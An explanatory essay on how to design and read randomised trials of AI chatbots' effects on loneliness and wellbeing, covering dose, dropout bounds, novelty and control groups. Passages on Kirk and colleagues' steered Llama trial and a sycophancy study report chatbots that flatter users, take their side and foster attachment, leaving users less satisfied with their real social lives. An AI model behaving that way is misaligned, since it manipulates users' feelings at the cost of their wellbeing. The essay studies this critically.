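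Suppose an app has no effect. Half of its users are determined to feel less lonely. They open the app on twenty days of the month, but they also join a choir and phone old friends, and their loneliness falls by two points. The other half open it on five days, change nothing else and stay as lonely as before. A chart of use against improvement would slope steeply upwards, and a larger sample would only make the slope look more certain.

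Users' motivation can also make a product look worse than it is. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more because they are having a bad month, so heavy use goes with worse outcomes even if every conversation helps a little. This could explain why the heavier users in Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial finished lonelier. The MIT Media Lab accepts that the trial can't show that heavier use caused the loneliness.

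The same caution applies to results that favour AI. 凤凰网 reports that people whose use of Claude increased over the six months felt slightly more capable by the end. Claude may have helped them, but a promotion could also explain both changes, by giving them harder work to bring to Claude and more confidence.

Length of use is no better as a measure of dose. PPC Land reported in March 2026 that, in an Anthropic analysis of a million conversations, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users. The gap remained after the analysts adjusted for task, model and country. People may learn to use Claude well, but the gap could also arise without any learning if those who get poor results leave within weeks.

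A randomised trial can compare the treatment effect in people who were heavy users beforehand with the effect in light users. In the deactivation trial, people with older ChatGPT accounts gained more from giving up AI, but heavier daily users did not. This comparison is more reliable than one based on use during the trial, because people within each group were randomly assigned to the ban. It doesn't show that years of using ChatGPT caused the larger effect, since early adopters may differ from later ones in age or occupation.

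Researchers who want to know the effect of the dose should assign it, for example by randomly limiting people to 5 or 30 minutes a day. If that is impractical, they can check whether people in a control arm who spend more time on the control activity also improve more. If frequent players of a word game improve as much as frequent users of a chatbot, motivation is a more likely explanation than the content of the chatbot's replies.

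### Assigned arms and encouragement designs

Comparing participants by assigned arm avoids the problem of self-chosen use, but it estimates only the effect of offering a product. A student deciding whether to use an app would rather know the effect of using it. An encouragement design can estimate this effect for some people.

In this design, chance decides who receives a push to use the product, such as an invitation or a reminder, and anyone in either group may use it or not. The estimate is

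effect of use = effect of assignment ÷ difference in uptake

Suppose a university with 4,000 students emails a random half of them about a free chatbot. Half of those who get the email use the chatbot, compared with 10% of the rest, who find it on their own. A month later, average loneliness is 0.06 SD lower in the emailed half. If only the 40% whose behaviour the email changed are responsible for this difference, the chatbot must have reduced their loneliness by

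0.06 ÷ (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.15 SD

Four assumptions matter here besides random assignment. The email has to change uptake, preferably by a lot. It must not put off anyone who would otherwise have used the chatbot. One student's email must not affect another's loneliness, an assumption that could fail if roommates share the app. Finally, the email must affect loneliness only by getting people to use the chatbot.

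The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy in a wellbeing trial. A friendly email or the gift of a free subscription may itself make a lonely student feel that somebody cares. The formula magnifies any such effect because it divides by the difference in uptake. If the email alone reduced average loneliness by 0.02 SD, it would account for 0.05 of the 0.15 SD credited to the chatbot. A short, dull email would be safer than a warm one, though it would probably persuade fewer people.

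The estimate applies only to students who use the chatbot because they got the email, not to those who would have used it anyway or those who ignore every email. Chance alone could also move the estimate of 0.15 SD by about 0.15 SD in either direction, even with all 4,000 students answering.

The same formula can adjust a trial for people who break its rules. In the deactivation trial, 81.4% of participants who finished the trial in the longer-ban arm fully complied. If the others had received no treatment, the reduction in loneliness among those who complied would be 0.10 ÷ 0.814, or about 0.12 SD. But someone who opened ChatGPT once on the tenth day had still given it up for most of the fortnight. Counting that person as untreated overstates the ban's effect, so 0.12 is probably too high.

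### Putting bounds on dropout

These methods don't help when outcomes are missing. In the deactivation trial, 263 of 306 people assigned the two-week ban completed the final survey (85.9%), compared with 237 of 319 assigned the one-day ban (74.3%). People in both arms earned the same for surveys, but those in the two-week arm could earn a much larger bonus for complying, which probably gave them more reason to stay.

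The gap could bias the result in either direction. If busy, sociable people left the one-day arm because they thought it wasn't worth their time, those who remained would be lonelier than average, and the longer ban would look more beneficial than it was. If the loneliest people left instead, the ban would look less beneficial than it was.

Zhao and colleagues used a statistical method that assumes missing answers can be predicted from the information people had already given. They got similar results when they gave more weight to participants who finished the study but resembled those who dropped out. Both methods can fail if someone stops replying because of a lonely week that no survey recorded.

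The economist David Lee's bounds do not require this assumption. They rest instead on monotonicity, the assumption that assignment affects staying in only one direction. Here it means that everyone who would finish in the one-day arm would also finish in the two-week arm. The two-week arm then contains people who would have finished in either arm, plus some who stayed only because they were assigned the longer ban. The share of these extra finishers is

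(85.9 − 74.3) ÷ 85.9 = 13.5%

The 13.5% is about 36 of the 263 people. Nobody can identify them, so Lee considers the two extremes. If they were the loneliest people in the arm, removing the top 13.5% of loneliness scores leaves a fair comparison. If they were the least lonely, removing the bottom 13.5% does. The true effect on people who would finish the trial whichever arm they were in lies between the two results.

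When scores follow a bell curve, removing the highest or lowest 13.5% moves the average by 0.25 SD. Researchers can narrow the bounds by trimming on each person's change since baseline, because changes vary less than scores do. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.8 between baseline and final loneliness.

| Trimmed from the two-week arm | Effect on loneliness, trimming final scores | Effect on loneliness, trimming changes |
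|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.10 SD | −0.10 SD |
| Top 13.5% (loneliest, or largest increases) | −0.35 SD | −0.26 SD |
| Bottom 13.5% (least lonely, or largest decreases) | 0.15 SD | 0.06 SD |

Both sets of bounds include zero, even before allowing for sampling error. Trimming changes in scores would exclude zero only if baseline and final scores had a correlation above about 0.92, which is unlikely for a measure of loneliness. The same calculation gives an upper bound of almost exactly zero for the fall of 0.16 SD two weeks after the ban, when 76.1% of one arm and 65.5% of the other answered.

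These are worst cases, and they don't show that dropout created the result. To reach the upper bound of 0.06, the 36 extra finishers would have to be the people whose loneliness fell most. They were more likely a mixture, which would make the bias much smaller. But this much dropout is enough to matter for an effect of 0.10 SD.

Monotonicity is doubtful here because the larger bonus encourages people to stay, but a two-week ban is also harder than a one-day ban. Someone who needs AI for work might finish the one-day arm but abandon the two-week arm after three days. If 5% of participants were like this, about 19% of the two-week arm's finishers would be people who would have dropped out of the one-day arm, and about 7% of the one-day arm's finishers would have dropped out of the two-week arm. Trimming 13.5% from one arm would then be too little. Even with equal dropout rates, the arms might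 not be comparable, because one could lose its busiest members and the other its loneliest.

Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. Researchers can offer both arms the same substantial payment for the final survey, separate from any payment for compliance, and tell people they can still answer if they have broken the rules. They can also follow up with a random sample of those who stop replying, using phone calls and higher payments. If 40 of the 50 people in such a sample reply, their answers show much more about the missing people than a statistical model can.

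### Fewer people who have never used AI

As AI spreads, trials of new users must recruit from an increasingly unusual group. When few people had tried a chatbot, almost anyone could be a non-user. People who still haven't tried one may dislike the technology, lack a suitable device or have no need for it. A trial can still test a chatbot's effect on them fairly if it randomly assigns who gets one, but the result may not apply to the much larger number of people who adopted AI willingly. Trials from different years may also get different results simply because the remaining non-users have changed.

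Recruiting existing users can also shrink the measured effect, because people in the control arm can keep using the AI they already have. Suppose regular chatbot use would reduce loneliness by 0.10 SD. If everyone in one arm used a chatbot and nobody in the other did, a trial would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting this. If 95% of the treatment arm and 70% of the control arm use one, the expected difference falls to 0.025 SD, and the trial needs about 50,000 people. A smaller trial would probably find no effect, and readers could conclude that chatbots make no difference, even though the trial tested only the effect of offering people one more chatbot.

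Zhao and colleagues argue that deactivation experiments will become more necessary for this reason. Existing users are easy to find, and taking AI away gives a clear contrast. But giving up AI does not simply reverse the effect of starting to use it. A woman who stopped asking her colleagues for help three years ago can't rebuild those relationships in a fortnight, so a short ban may not reveal most of what she lost. She may also have forgotten how to do tasks she now leaves to AI, and the frustration of relearning them would make life without AI look worse than it was before she started using it.

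## Novelty and the timing of outcome measures

Novelty can affect trials that ask daily users to give up ChatGPT as well as trials that introduce it to new users. In both cases, part of the early change may fade as people adjust, but most trials end too soon to show whether it does. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so that result may be due to too little long-term data as much as to a fading benefit.

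### What a shrinking effect can mean

A new companion app may cheer people up because they are curious about it, try every feature and show it to their friends. That part of the benefit disappears when their curiosity fades. But an effect can also shrink for reasons unrelated to novelty.

Mood ratings can return to their earlier level because people adapt to a lasting benefit. Suppose a chatbot teaches a woman to sleep an hour longer. Three months later she still sleeps the extra hour, but she now thinks of it as normal and rates her mood as she did before. Her ratings would look the same if she had only enjoyed the chatbot's novelty and then grown tired of it. A record of her sleep would distinguish the two cases, and taking the benefit away might too. She should feel worse if she loses the extra hour of sleep, but not if she loses a chatbot she no longer enjoys.

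Participants can also get bored with the survey. If 30% of the people in each arm start ticking the middle box without reading, the measured difference between the arms shrinks from 1 point to 0.7, although nobody's feelings have changed.

Learning has the opposite effect to novelty and makes early results too low. People need time to find out what an assistant does well, and a breathing exercise may not help until someone has practised it for a few weeks. If the benefit of skill grows as fast as the excitement fades, the effect stays level throughout the trial, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that there was no learning or novelty effect.

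### A simple model

If we leave learning aside, the effect of a product after *t* weeks can be written as

effect at time t = L + N × exp(−t/k)

L is the lasting part and N is the novelty part at the start. k sets how slowly the novelty fades: after k weeks, about 37% of it is left. Averaged over the first T weeks, the effect is

L + N × (k/T) × (1 − exp(−T/k))

The table uses invented values of L = 0.05 SD, N = 0.30 SD and k = 2 weeks.

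| Weeks since the start | Effect at that moment (SD) | Average effect so far (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 26 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

A two-week trial of this product would overstate its value to someone who keeps it for half a year, because the average effect is 0.24 SD over two weeks but only 0.07 SD over 26 weeks. The measured effect also depends on the period a question covers. On the last day of the two-week trial, asking people how they feel now would show an effect of 0.16 SD, while asking about the past two weeks would show one closer to 0.24 SD.

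A second survey at week four would show that the effect is shrinking, but not where it will level off. The values at weeks two and four (0.16 and 0.09) also fit a product with no lasting benefit, whose novelty effect starts at 0.28 and fades with k = 3.5 weeks. A third survey at week six, with an effect of 0.065, would be enough to calculate the lasting effect if the measurements were perfect, but real measurements contain error. If chance moved the week-four figure from 0.09 to 0.11, the same calculation would put the lasting effect at −0.34 instead of 0.05. Measuring the late effect is much safer than calculating it from early ones.

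A single late measurement has a different weakness. It can't distinguish a fading effect from the effect of dropout. Imagine an app that permanently improves the mood of half its users by 0.30 SD and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is 0.15 SD and never fades. But if four-fifths of the people it helped stop answering surveys because they feel better, the average among the remaining respondents is only 0.05 SD. Without earlier surveys showing that the people who left had been doing well, researchers could mistake this lasting benefit for one that had mostly worn off.

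### Four weeks with a friendlier AI

Kirk and colleagues measured people's reactions often enough to track how they changed. Their 2,028 participants, chosen to match the UK adult population on age, gender and race, talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. They rated it after each conversation, answered questions about attachment every Friday, and completed mental health scales before and after the four weeks.

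The AI was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. To adjust its friendliness, the researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it writes. Adding the vector made the model relationship-seeking, so it joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and showed interest in the user as a friend might. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five vector strengths, from −1 to +1, a topic (personal matters or UK politics), and an AI that did or did not remember earlier conversations.

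Steering has an advantage over written instructions in a month-long trial. In tests, users could largely undo written instructions by asking the model to change its style, but the steered model barely changed when asked. Participants' ratings are therefore unlikely to have changed because they talked the AI into behaving differently. However, stronger relationship-seeking also made the model more sycophantic, so the steering vector changed more than friendliness.

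After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, so a single-session test would have overestimated the advantage nearly threefold. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Novelty explains the fall better than the rise, which looks more like participants learning to appreciate a plainer style.

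Boredom with the survey is an unlikely explanation, because careless answering should shrink every difference, and some grew. After the first week, people discussing personal matters relied on the AI 7 points more than people discussing politics. After the fourth week, the difference was 10 points.

It is less clear where the decline would have ended. Kirk and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ratings, and if those lines continued, the gap would disappear about twelve sessions after the study finished. A curve like the one in the model above could instead level off at 3 or 4 points. Four weeks of data are not enough to distinguish the two.

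The lift in mood followed a similar course. Averaged over the month, the friendly versions improved mood after a conversation by 2.53 percentage points more than the distant ones (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.69). Their effect fell by 0.12 points per session, while that of the distant versions fell by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. If both declines were steady, the gap shrank from about 3.3 points to 1.8.

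Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Those with friendly versions scored 6 points higher on average, and scores rose in every group by about 2 points a week. People who had used friendly versions also scored nearly 6 points higher on interest in seeking AI companionship in future. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to their AI in unpaid time, and 44% did so.

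Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting an experience more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research. The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for declining appeal. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the question changed meaning because the conversations were ending for good. On the first three Fridays, they were only pausing until Monday. The researchers also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, but they based this on the direction of each person's trends, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly at the end would count.

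The early appeal did not lead to better emotional or social health after a month. People assigned personal topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned politics, by 0.06 SD. Dropout can't easily explain these results, because 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session, and the rate did not differ between the arms.

The trial had no randomised arm without AI. The closest comparison is a separate study in which 1,506 people talked to the AI once and answered the mental health questions again a month later. People who had discussed personal matters with the AI all month were no better off than this group, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

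### Six months with a mental health app

In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) found sizeable effects after half a year, when the effects should have been small if novelty explained most of the benefit of AI products. They recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety and gave a random half free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, guided exercises, self-assessments and an AI chatbot. The app draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood. The other half could use the app only after six months. Everyone received $15 for taking part.

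| | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on mental health (SD) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Effect on sleep (SD) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Effect on healthy behaviours (SD) | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Reduction in loneliness (SD) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Treatment arm using the app that week | 56% | 36% | 10% |
| Control arm answering the survey | 95% | 94% | 82% |

The mental health index combines depression, anxiety, stress and general wellbeing. Its effect lasted although most women soon stopped using the app. The same three researchers' summary, *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (2026), reports that 82% had opened it in the first week but only 22% were still active at three months. Survey dropout is a minor concern, because the share of women answering the six-month survey differed by only 0.2 percentage points between the arms. The results also barely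 changed when the researchers kept only the 1,562 women who had answered all three follow-up surveys, so a changing mix of respondents doesn't explain why the effects stayed level over time.

At three months, the researchers randomly chose half of the treatment arm to keep full access, while the other half kept only the mood diary. Three months later, the women who had lost full access were still 0.26 SD ahead of the control arm, and those who had kept it were 0.23 SD ahead. These results are consistent with longer access having any effect from a gain of about 0.10 SD to a loss of 0.16 SD, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. But the benefit the women already had did not depend on continuing to use the whole app.

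A very slow novelty effect seems unlikely to explain these figures. If the whole benefit were novelty, k would have to be about 99 weeks for the effect to fall only from 0.31 SD at one month to 0.25 at six. Even if the true effect at six months were at the bottom of its confidence interval (0.16), k would be about 33 weeks. It is hard to believe that women stayed excited for that long about an app that most of them had stopped opening within two months.

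Weekly mood reports also suggest that the effect was not purely novelty. The researchers sent participants a message each week asking them to choose a happy, neutral or sad face. In the first week, women with the app were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the happy face. The gap reached about 20 points in weeks four to six, then shrank but did not disappear. A pure novelty effect would have been largest at the start. The rise looks more like learning, and the later decline may partly reflect novelty wearing off. These reports are less reliable than the surveys because non-response was 9 points higher in the treatment arm.

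Angelucci and colleagues think the app taught habits that outlasted it. At six months, women in the treatment arm still did breathing exercises on about 0.4 more days a week than women in the control arm, and the difference was about the same for keeping to a sleep routine. The difference in writing about thoughts and feelings had shrunk from 0.84 days a week at two months to 0.26, which would make sense if many of the treated women had been writing in the app.

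Persistence rules out a short burst of enthusiasm as the main explanation, but it does not show that the benefit stayed the same size. The estimated drop between the first month and the sixth was 0.06 SD (confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.17), so the effect could have fallen by as much as half. The effects on stress and healthy behaviours declined significantly.

Persistence also does not rule out influences that last as long as the benefit does. Hope on the first day could lead someone to start exercising, and the exercise could keep her well for months. A self-help book might have taught the same habits. Participants might also exaggerate equally in every survey. To test for this, the researchers told a random fifth of participants at the end that the research team expected the app to improve wellbeing, then repeated a short scale of depression and anxiety. The treatment effect did not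 grow, but the test was imprecise. Its confidence interval includes added exaggeration of up to 0.50 points, compared with a total app effect of 0.55 points on that scale.

### Effects that build up

Some effects are too small to notice in a first session. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants discussed personal problems over three weeks with an AI that took their side, a neutral one or one that challenged them. People with the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it from the beginning, and the feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral AI. They may have learned to confide in it more effectively or become fonder of it. The AI can't have been getting to know them, because the researchers wiped its memory after every conversation.

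By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD), though they spent no less time with others. A trial that measured only mood after each conversation would have missed this, because users of the sycophantic AI consistently felt better after talking to it.

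The evidence that these effects build up is limited. Of the measures taken after every conversation, only feeling understood rose over the three weeks. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and persisted. The researchers leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months of use, and they did not follow participants after the conversations stopped.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, participants' sense that the AI understood them and was connected to them fell by 1.7 points a week, and somewhat faster with friendlier versions. The two trials differed in the model, the topics and the questions, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Researchers can't assume that a first impression is too high or too low, so they have to measure it again.

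### Remedies and what they miss

Repeated surveys are the simplest remedy. They are best spaced closely at first, when novelty fades fastest, and further apart later, for example at weeks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 26. Reporting the effect at each survey among people who answered all of them helps to separate a fading effect from dropout, although those people may be unusual. More surveys also increase boredom and the chance that the questions themselves affect people. To limit both, researchers can survey everyone at the start and end, and a random third of each arm at each point in between.

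A follow-up after access ends shows which effects last. In the week a companion app disappears, users may be upset about losing it, as Kirk and colleagues' participants seemed to be, and a survey then would measure that upset along with any lasting benefit. A month later the upset may have passed. How long to wait depends on the claim being tested. A UK trial of AI advice followed up with its participants after two to three weeks. Some people will have downloaded a rival app in the meantime, so researchers need to ask about that too.

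Staggered starts can separate novelty from boredom with the survey. Chance decides when each person receives the product, while everyone answers surveys on the same dates. In week ten, average loneliness on a scale from 0 to 10 might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Group | Time with the chatbot | Surveys answered before | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in week 0 | 10 weeks | 4 | 4.8 |
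| Started in week 8 | 2 weeks | 4 | 4.5 |
| Not yet started | None | 4 | 5.0 |

The chatbot reduces loneliness by 0.5 points after two weeks and by 0.2 after ten. Season and survey fatigue can't explain the difference, because all three groups answered the same number of surveys on the same dates. Adaptation could explain it, since people in the first group may have got used to a benefit they still have. Staggered starts also need more people than a two-arm trial, and the comparison is muddled if the company releases a new version in week eight that makes the chatbot feel new to everybody.

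Another option is to recruit people who are already used to the product. Zhao and colleagues required participants to be regular ChatGPT users, so curiosity about the assistant can't have influenced their results much. But the ban was new to participants, and some may have enjoyed the challenge for a few days, which would make life without AI look better than it is. Early frustration would make it look worse. Loneliness was still lower two weeks after the ban ended, when excitement about the ban should have faded.

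Experienced users are also a selected group, because people who disliked the product have already stopped using it. Researchers can reduce this problem by recruiting new users, giving all of them the product for two months, and then taking it away from a randomly chosen half. Everyone who reaches that point is past the first excitement, and the researchers know who quit before then. However, the effect of losing a product may not be the opposite of the effect of getting one.

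### When a late survey misses a real benefit

Measuring an effect only after six months can also miss a product's short-term benefits. Painkillers, for example, are judged by whether they relieve pain soon after they are taken. If a chatbot helps someone through the two weeks after a break-up, that relief is real, even if she would have recovered within six months without it.

Recovery from a break-up would also shrink the measured effect. Most people in the control arm recover too, so the gap between the arms closes even though no chatbot user has become worse off. In the Mexican trial, the average depression score in the control arm fell from 12.3 to 11.2 points between the first and sixth months. The effect lasted only because women with the app also kept improving.

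A fairer measure is the area under the effect curve, which adds up the benefit over time. An effect of 0.10 SD that lasts ten weeks counts as 1 SD-week, and so does an effect of 0.50 SD that lasts two. In the model above, the product delivers 1.9 SD-weeks over half a year, of which novelty provides 0.6. A two-week trial would favour this product over one with a steady effect of 0.10 SD, by 0.24 to 0.10. Over 26 weeks, however, the steady product delivers more, at 2.6 SD-weeks. Its running total moves ahead after about 12 weeks, so which product is better depends on how long people need help.

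Angelucci and colleagues used this method to compare the app's cost with that of other treatments. Joining their three estimates with straight lines gives an area of about 1.6 SD-months, or an average of 0.27 SD over the six months. They ran no full survey between the second and sixth months, so the calculation assumes that the effect changed at a steady rate during that time.

The area under the curve can still overstate a product's benefit if early scores reflect politeness or hope. It can also give the same result for a large, brief benefit and a small, lasting one, though the difference might matter to someone in a crisis. Researchers therefore need to decide before the trial which benefit they are testing for and which survey will count as the main result. Otherwise, a company could pick whichever of the five surveys made its app look best, and a critic could pick the one that made it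 look worst.

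## Active controls: what the comparison group should receive

The choice of comparison group can change a result as much as the timing of the surveys. The same chatbot could improve wellbeing more than being on a waitlist, about as much as reading a self-help book, and less than talking to a friendly classmate. Each comparison answers a different question, so researchers have to decide which question they want to answer before they choose what the control group receives.

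### A ladder of controls

The table arranges controls by how much they have in common with the treatment. Each row adds something to what the two arms share.

| What the control arm receives | Question the trial answers | What both arms now share | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a place on a waitlist | Is the chatbot better than going without? | The passing of time and the surveys | Everything that comes with the chatbot |
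| Regular contact, such as a weekly message | Is it better than attention? | Contact with the research team | The activity, its novelty and its promise |
| A similar activity, such as word games or a self-help website | Is it better than another use of the same time? | Time, effort and routine | Conversation |
| A matched chatbot with a different topic or one feature removed | Does this content or feature matter? | Conversation and the look of the app | The content or feature under test |

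The invented companion chatbot in the first section led its waitlist by 0.50 SD. If the control arm had received the same weekly messages and gift cards, the lead would have been 0.35 SD. If it had also received an equally new and equally promising app without the companion, the lead would have been 0.10 SD. (The last step works only if participants really do expect as much from the substitute.)

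The best control depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform, so the strictest control is not always the right one. Someone who can get no other help needs to know whether a chatbot is better than nothing. A university with money for one programme needs to know whether the chatbot is better than a self-help course. A designer deciding whether to keep a memory feature needs to compare the same chatbot with and without it.

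A human partner is hard to place on the ladder because people differ from chatbots in many ways at once. Comparing the two therefore gives little evidence about which ingredient matters, but it can help someone choose between paying for a chatbot and organising a befriending scheme.

*Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (2026) is Druart, Faria and colleagues' plan for a review of how trials choose their controls. They warn that researchers often compare a highly engaging chatbot with something minimal, such as a little educational material, which can inflate the chatbot's benefit. They suggest that a good control may need to match the chatbot's notifications, interface and level of interaction as well as the time spent. They also warn that a control may contain something that works and so hide a real effect.

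### Better than waiting

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), researchers at Dartmouth College tested their therapy chatbot, Therabot, against a waitlist. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Compared with the waitlist, Therabot reduced symptoms of depression by 0.85 to 0.90 SD, anxiety by 0.79 to 0.84 SD and eating problems by 0.63 to 0.82 SD.

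These are large effects, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The waitlist also controls for recovery over time and regression to the mean, which probably matter a great deal in a trial that recruits people while they are unwell. But the treatment group received daily prompts, a new app and a reason for hope as well as the therapy. According to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, the researchers gave three reasons for Therabot's success: it draws on established therapies, people can use it at any time, and it converses naturally. A comparison with a waitlist can't show which of these mattered, or whether any of them did.

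Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. No arm of the trial was treated by a professional, so these user ratings don't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist.

A waitlist may also make people report feeling worse than they would have without the trial. They may be disappointed, as people in the control arm of the German basic income trial seem to have been. Someone who expects a free chatbot in two months may put off calling a counsellor or trying another app. Others may emphasise their difficulties in case the researchers give priority to those who need help most. All of this would make the chatbot look better than it is. A waitlist could also have the opposite effect, since knowing that help is coming can be a comfort.

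The Flourish trial shows why the choice of comparison group matters. Cachia and colleagues distinguish between "boosting", in which students with the app improve, and "buffering", in which they hold steady while the waitlist declines. Belonging and resilience fit the first pattern, rising among students with the app and staying roughly flat on the waitlist. Mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of meaning and good relationships) fit the second, holding steady with the app and falling without it.

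Cachia and colleagues interpret the second pattern as protection against the strains of the semester, but disappointment among students on the waitlist would produce the same pattern. This objection applies less to the boosting results, which come mainly from a change among students who had the app. Demand effects or hope could still have caused that change.

The Flourish waitlist comparison was fairer than many. Both arms earned the same course credit, and 74% of the treatment arm and 70% of the control arm answered the final survey. The treatment arm's lead in pleasant feelings grew from 0.23 SD at week four to 0.33 SD at week six, so it didn't fade as a short-lived novelty effect would. The trial found no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Participants with a general wish to praise the app should have reported improvements there too, although an app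 that promises flourishing may lead people to expect gains in happiness more than relief from symptoms.

As further evidence, Cachia and colleagues note that 58% of students who described their experience of the app mentioned better overall wellbeing without being asked about it. The waitlist group had no app to describe, so there is no comparison figure. In a British trial, control participants had a chatbot to which they could attribute any improvement.

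### Advice, or a chat about hobbies

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 UK adults. Participants chose a topic from health, careers or relationships, answered questions about it, and then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They were randomly assigned to one of nine versions of the conversation. In eight of them, GPT-4o discussed the person's problem. These eight varied in whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for concrete steps, and whether GPT-4o could see the person's details and earlier answers. In the ninth, the control, participants talked with GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

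This is one of the stronger types of control, because both arms had the same model, 20 minutes, surveys and pay. An automated check found that 98.5% of conversations stayed on the assigned kind of topic. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, with no sign that dropout differed between arms.

| Outcome | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the AI's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
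| Wellbeing just after the conversation, compared with hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | Reference |
| Wellbeing two to three weeks later, compared with hobby chat | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | Reference |
| Extra "made me feel better" rating among people who followed advice, on a 5-point scale | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The brackets show 95% intervals. The wellbeing score combines ten questionnaires on mood, symptoms, sleep, work and social life.

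The immediate difference of −0.09, with the advice group behind, could mean that twenty minutes on a problem such as a troubled marriage lowered people's mood, or that the same time on a hobby such as gardening raised it. Luettgau and colleagues sometimes give the first explanation, but they also say that talking about a hobby gave people a temporary lift. A third arm that answered the questionnaires before and after a quiet break would have helped to separate the two effects.

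Of the people who had only discussed hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed advice. GPT-4o gave advice in these conversations too, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. It might suggest a local class to someone who mentions painting, or new games to someone who likes board games. The hobby arm therefore still received plenty of advice, though not about personal problems.

At the follow-up, the researchers asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" In both arms, people who had followed advice gave ratings about one point higher than people who hadn't. Their wellbeing had also improved more, by 0.11 in the advice arm and 0.17 in the hobby arm. Chatting about hobbies produced nearly the same pattern as getting advice from the AI. Without the hobby arm, the trial would have looked like strong evidence for AI advice, because three-quarters of people took the advice, and those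 who did said it helped and showed greater improvement in wellbeing.

Several things could explain why the hobby group credited the advice. Trying a new game or going to a painting class may cheer people up. People who act on suggestions may also be more motivated or have more free time, and might have improved anyway. The question is also leading, because it presupposes that the person followed some advice and asks whether it helped.

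Luettgau and colleagues also raise the possibility of demand effects: some people may report both following the advice and feeling better because "they believe that this is what the study expects of them". The trial can't rule this out, because all its evidence on advice-following comes from participants' own reports. Demand effects are probably similar in the two arms, since participants in both talked to an AI and answered the same questions. They could therefore account for the high ratings in both arms without distorting the comparison between them.

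In each version, roughly 6% to 8% of participants had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, and the rates were much the same in the control arm, where participants chatted about hobbies. Without that control, a critic could also have cited the worsening as evidence that taking advice from a chatbot is harmful.

The eight advice versions allow even closer comparisons. People whose AI could see their personal details followed its advice slightly more often than people whose AI could not (77.7% against 73.6%), and their wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. But the personalised versions were no better than hobby chat (the difference was almost exactly zero, −0.06 to 0.06). Without the hobby chat group, personalisation would have looked like a small success.

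The trial supports the conclusion that one session of personal advice did not improve wellbeing more than one session about hobbies. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's full title that AI advice "does not improve their well-being". Wellbeing was back to roughly its starting level in both arms by the follow-up, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting effect. But that is a before-and-after comparison, and a single conversation is a weak test of an adviser people might consult every week.

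### Word games, a stranger and a website

Three other trials used controls without AI. None found that a chatbot did better than the control on the trial's main measures of loneliness or wellbeing, but the reasons may differ.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* used word games as the control for three weeks of talking to Replika. This was a sensible choice because the games involve words and a daily routine but no social contact. The researchers also asked both groups whether their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships, so that the word-game group's answers would show what people report about a task that should have no effect on them.

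Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the arms. Word games are unlikely to relieve loneliness much, so the control probably didn't mask a large benefit. But the trial could have missed a small one, because with 183 people, chance alone can move the difference between the arms by about 0.29 SD in either direction, or about 0.17 SD after adjusting for baseline scores that have a 0.8 correlation with final scores.

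People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their social lives more, but this perception was not randomly assigned. Someone who longs for company may both see the app as more humanlike and notice more effects from it.

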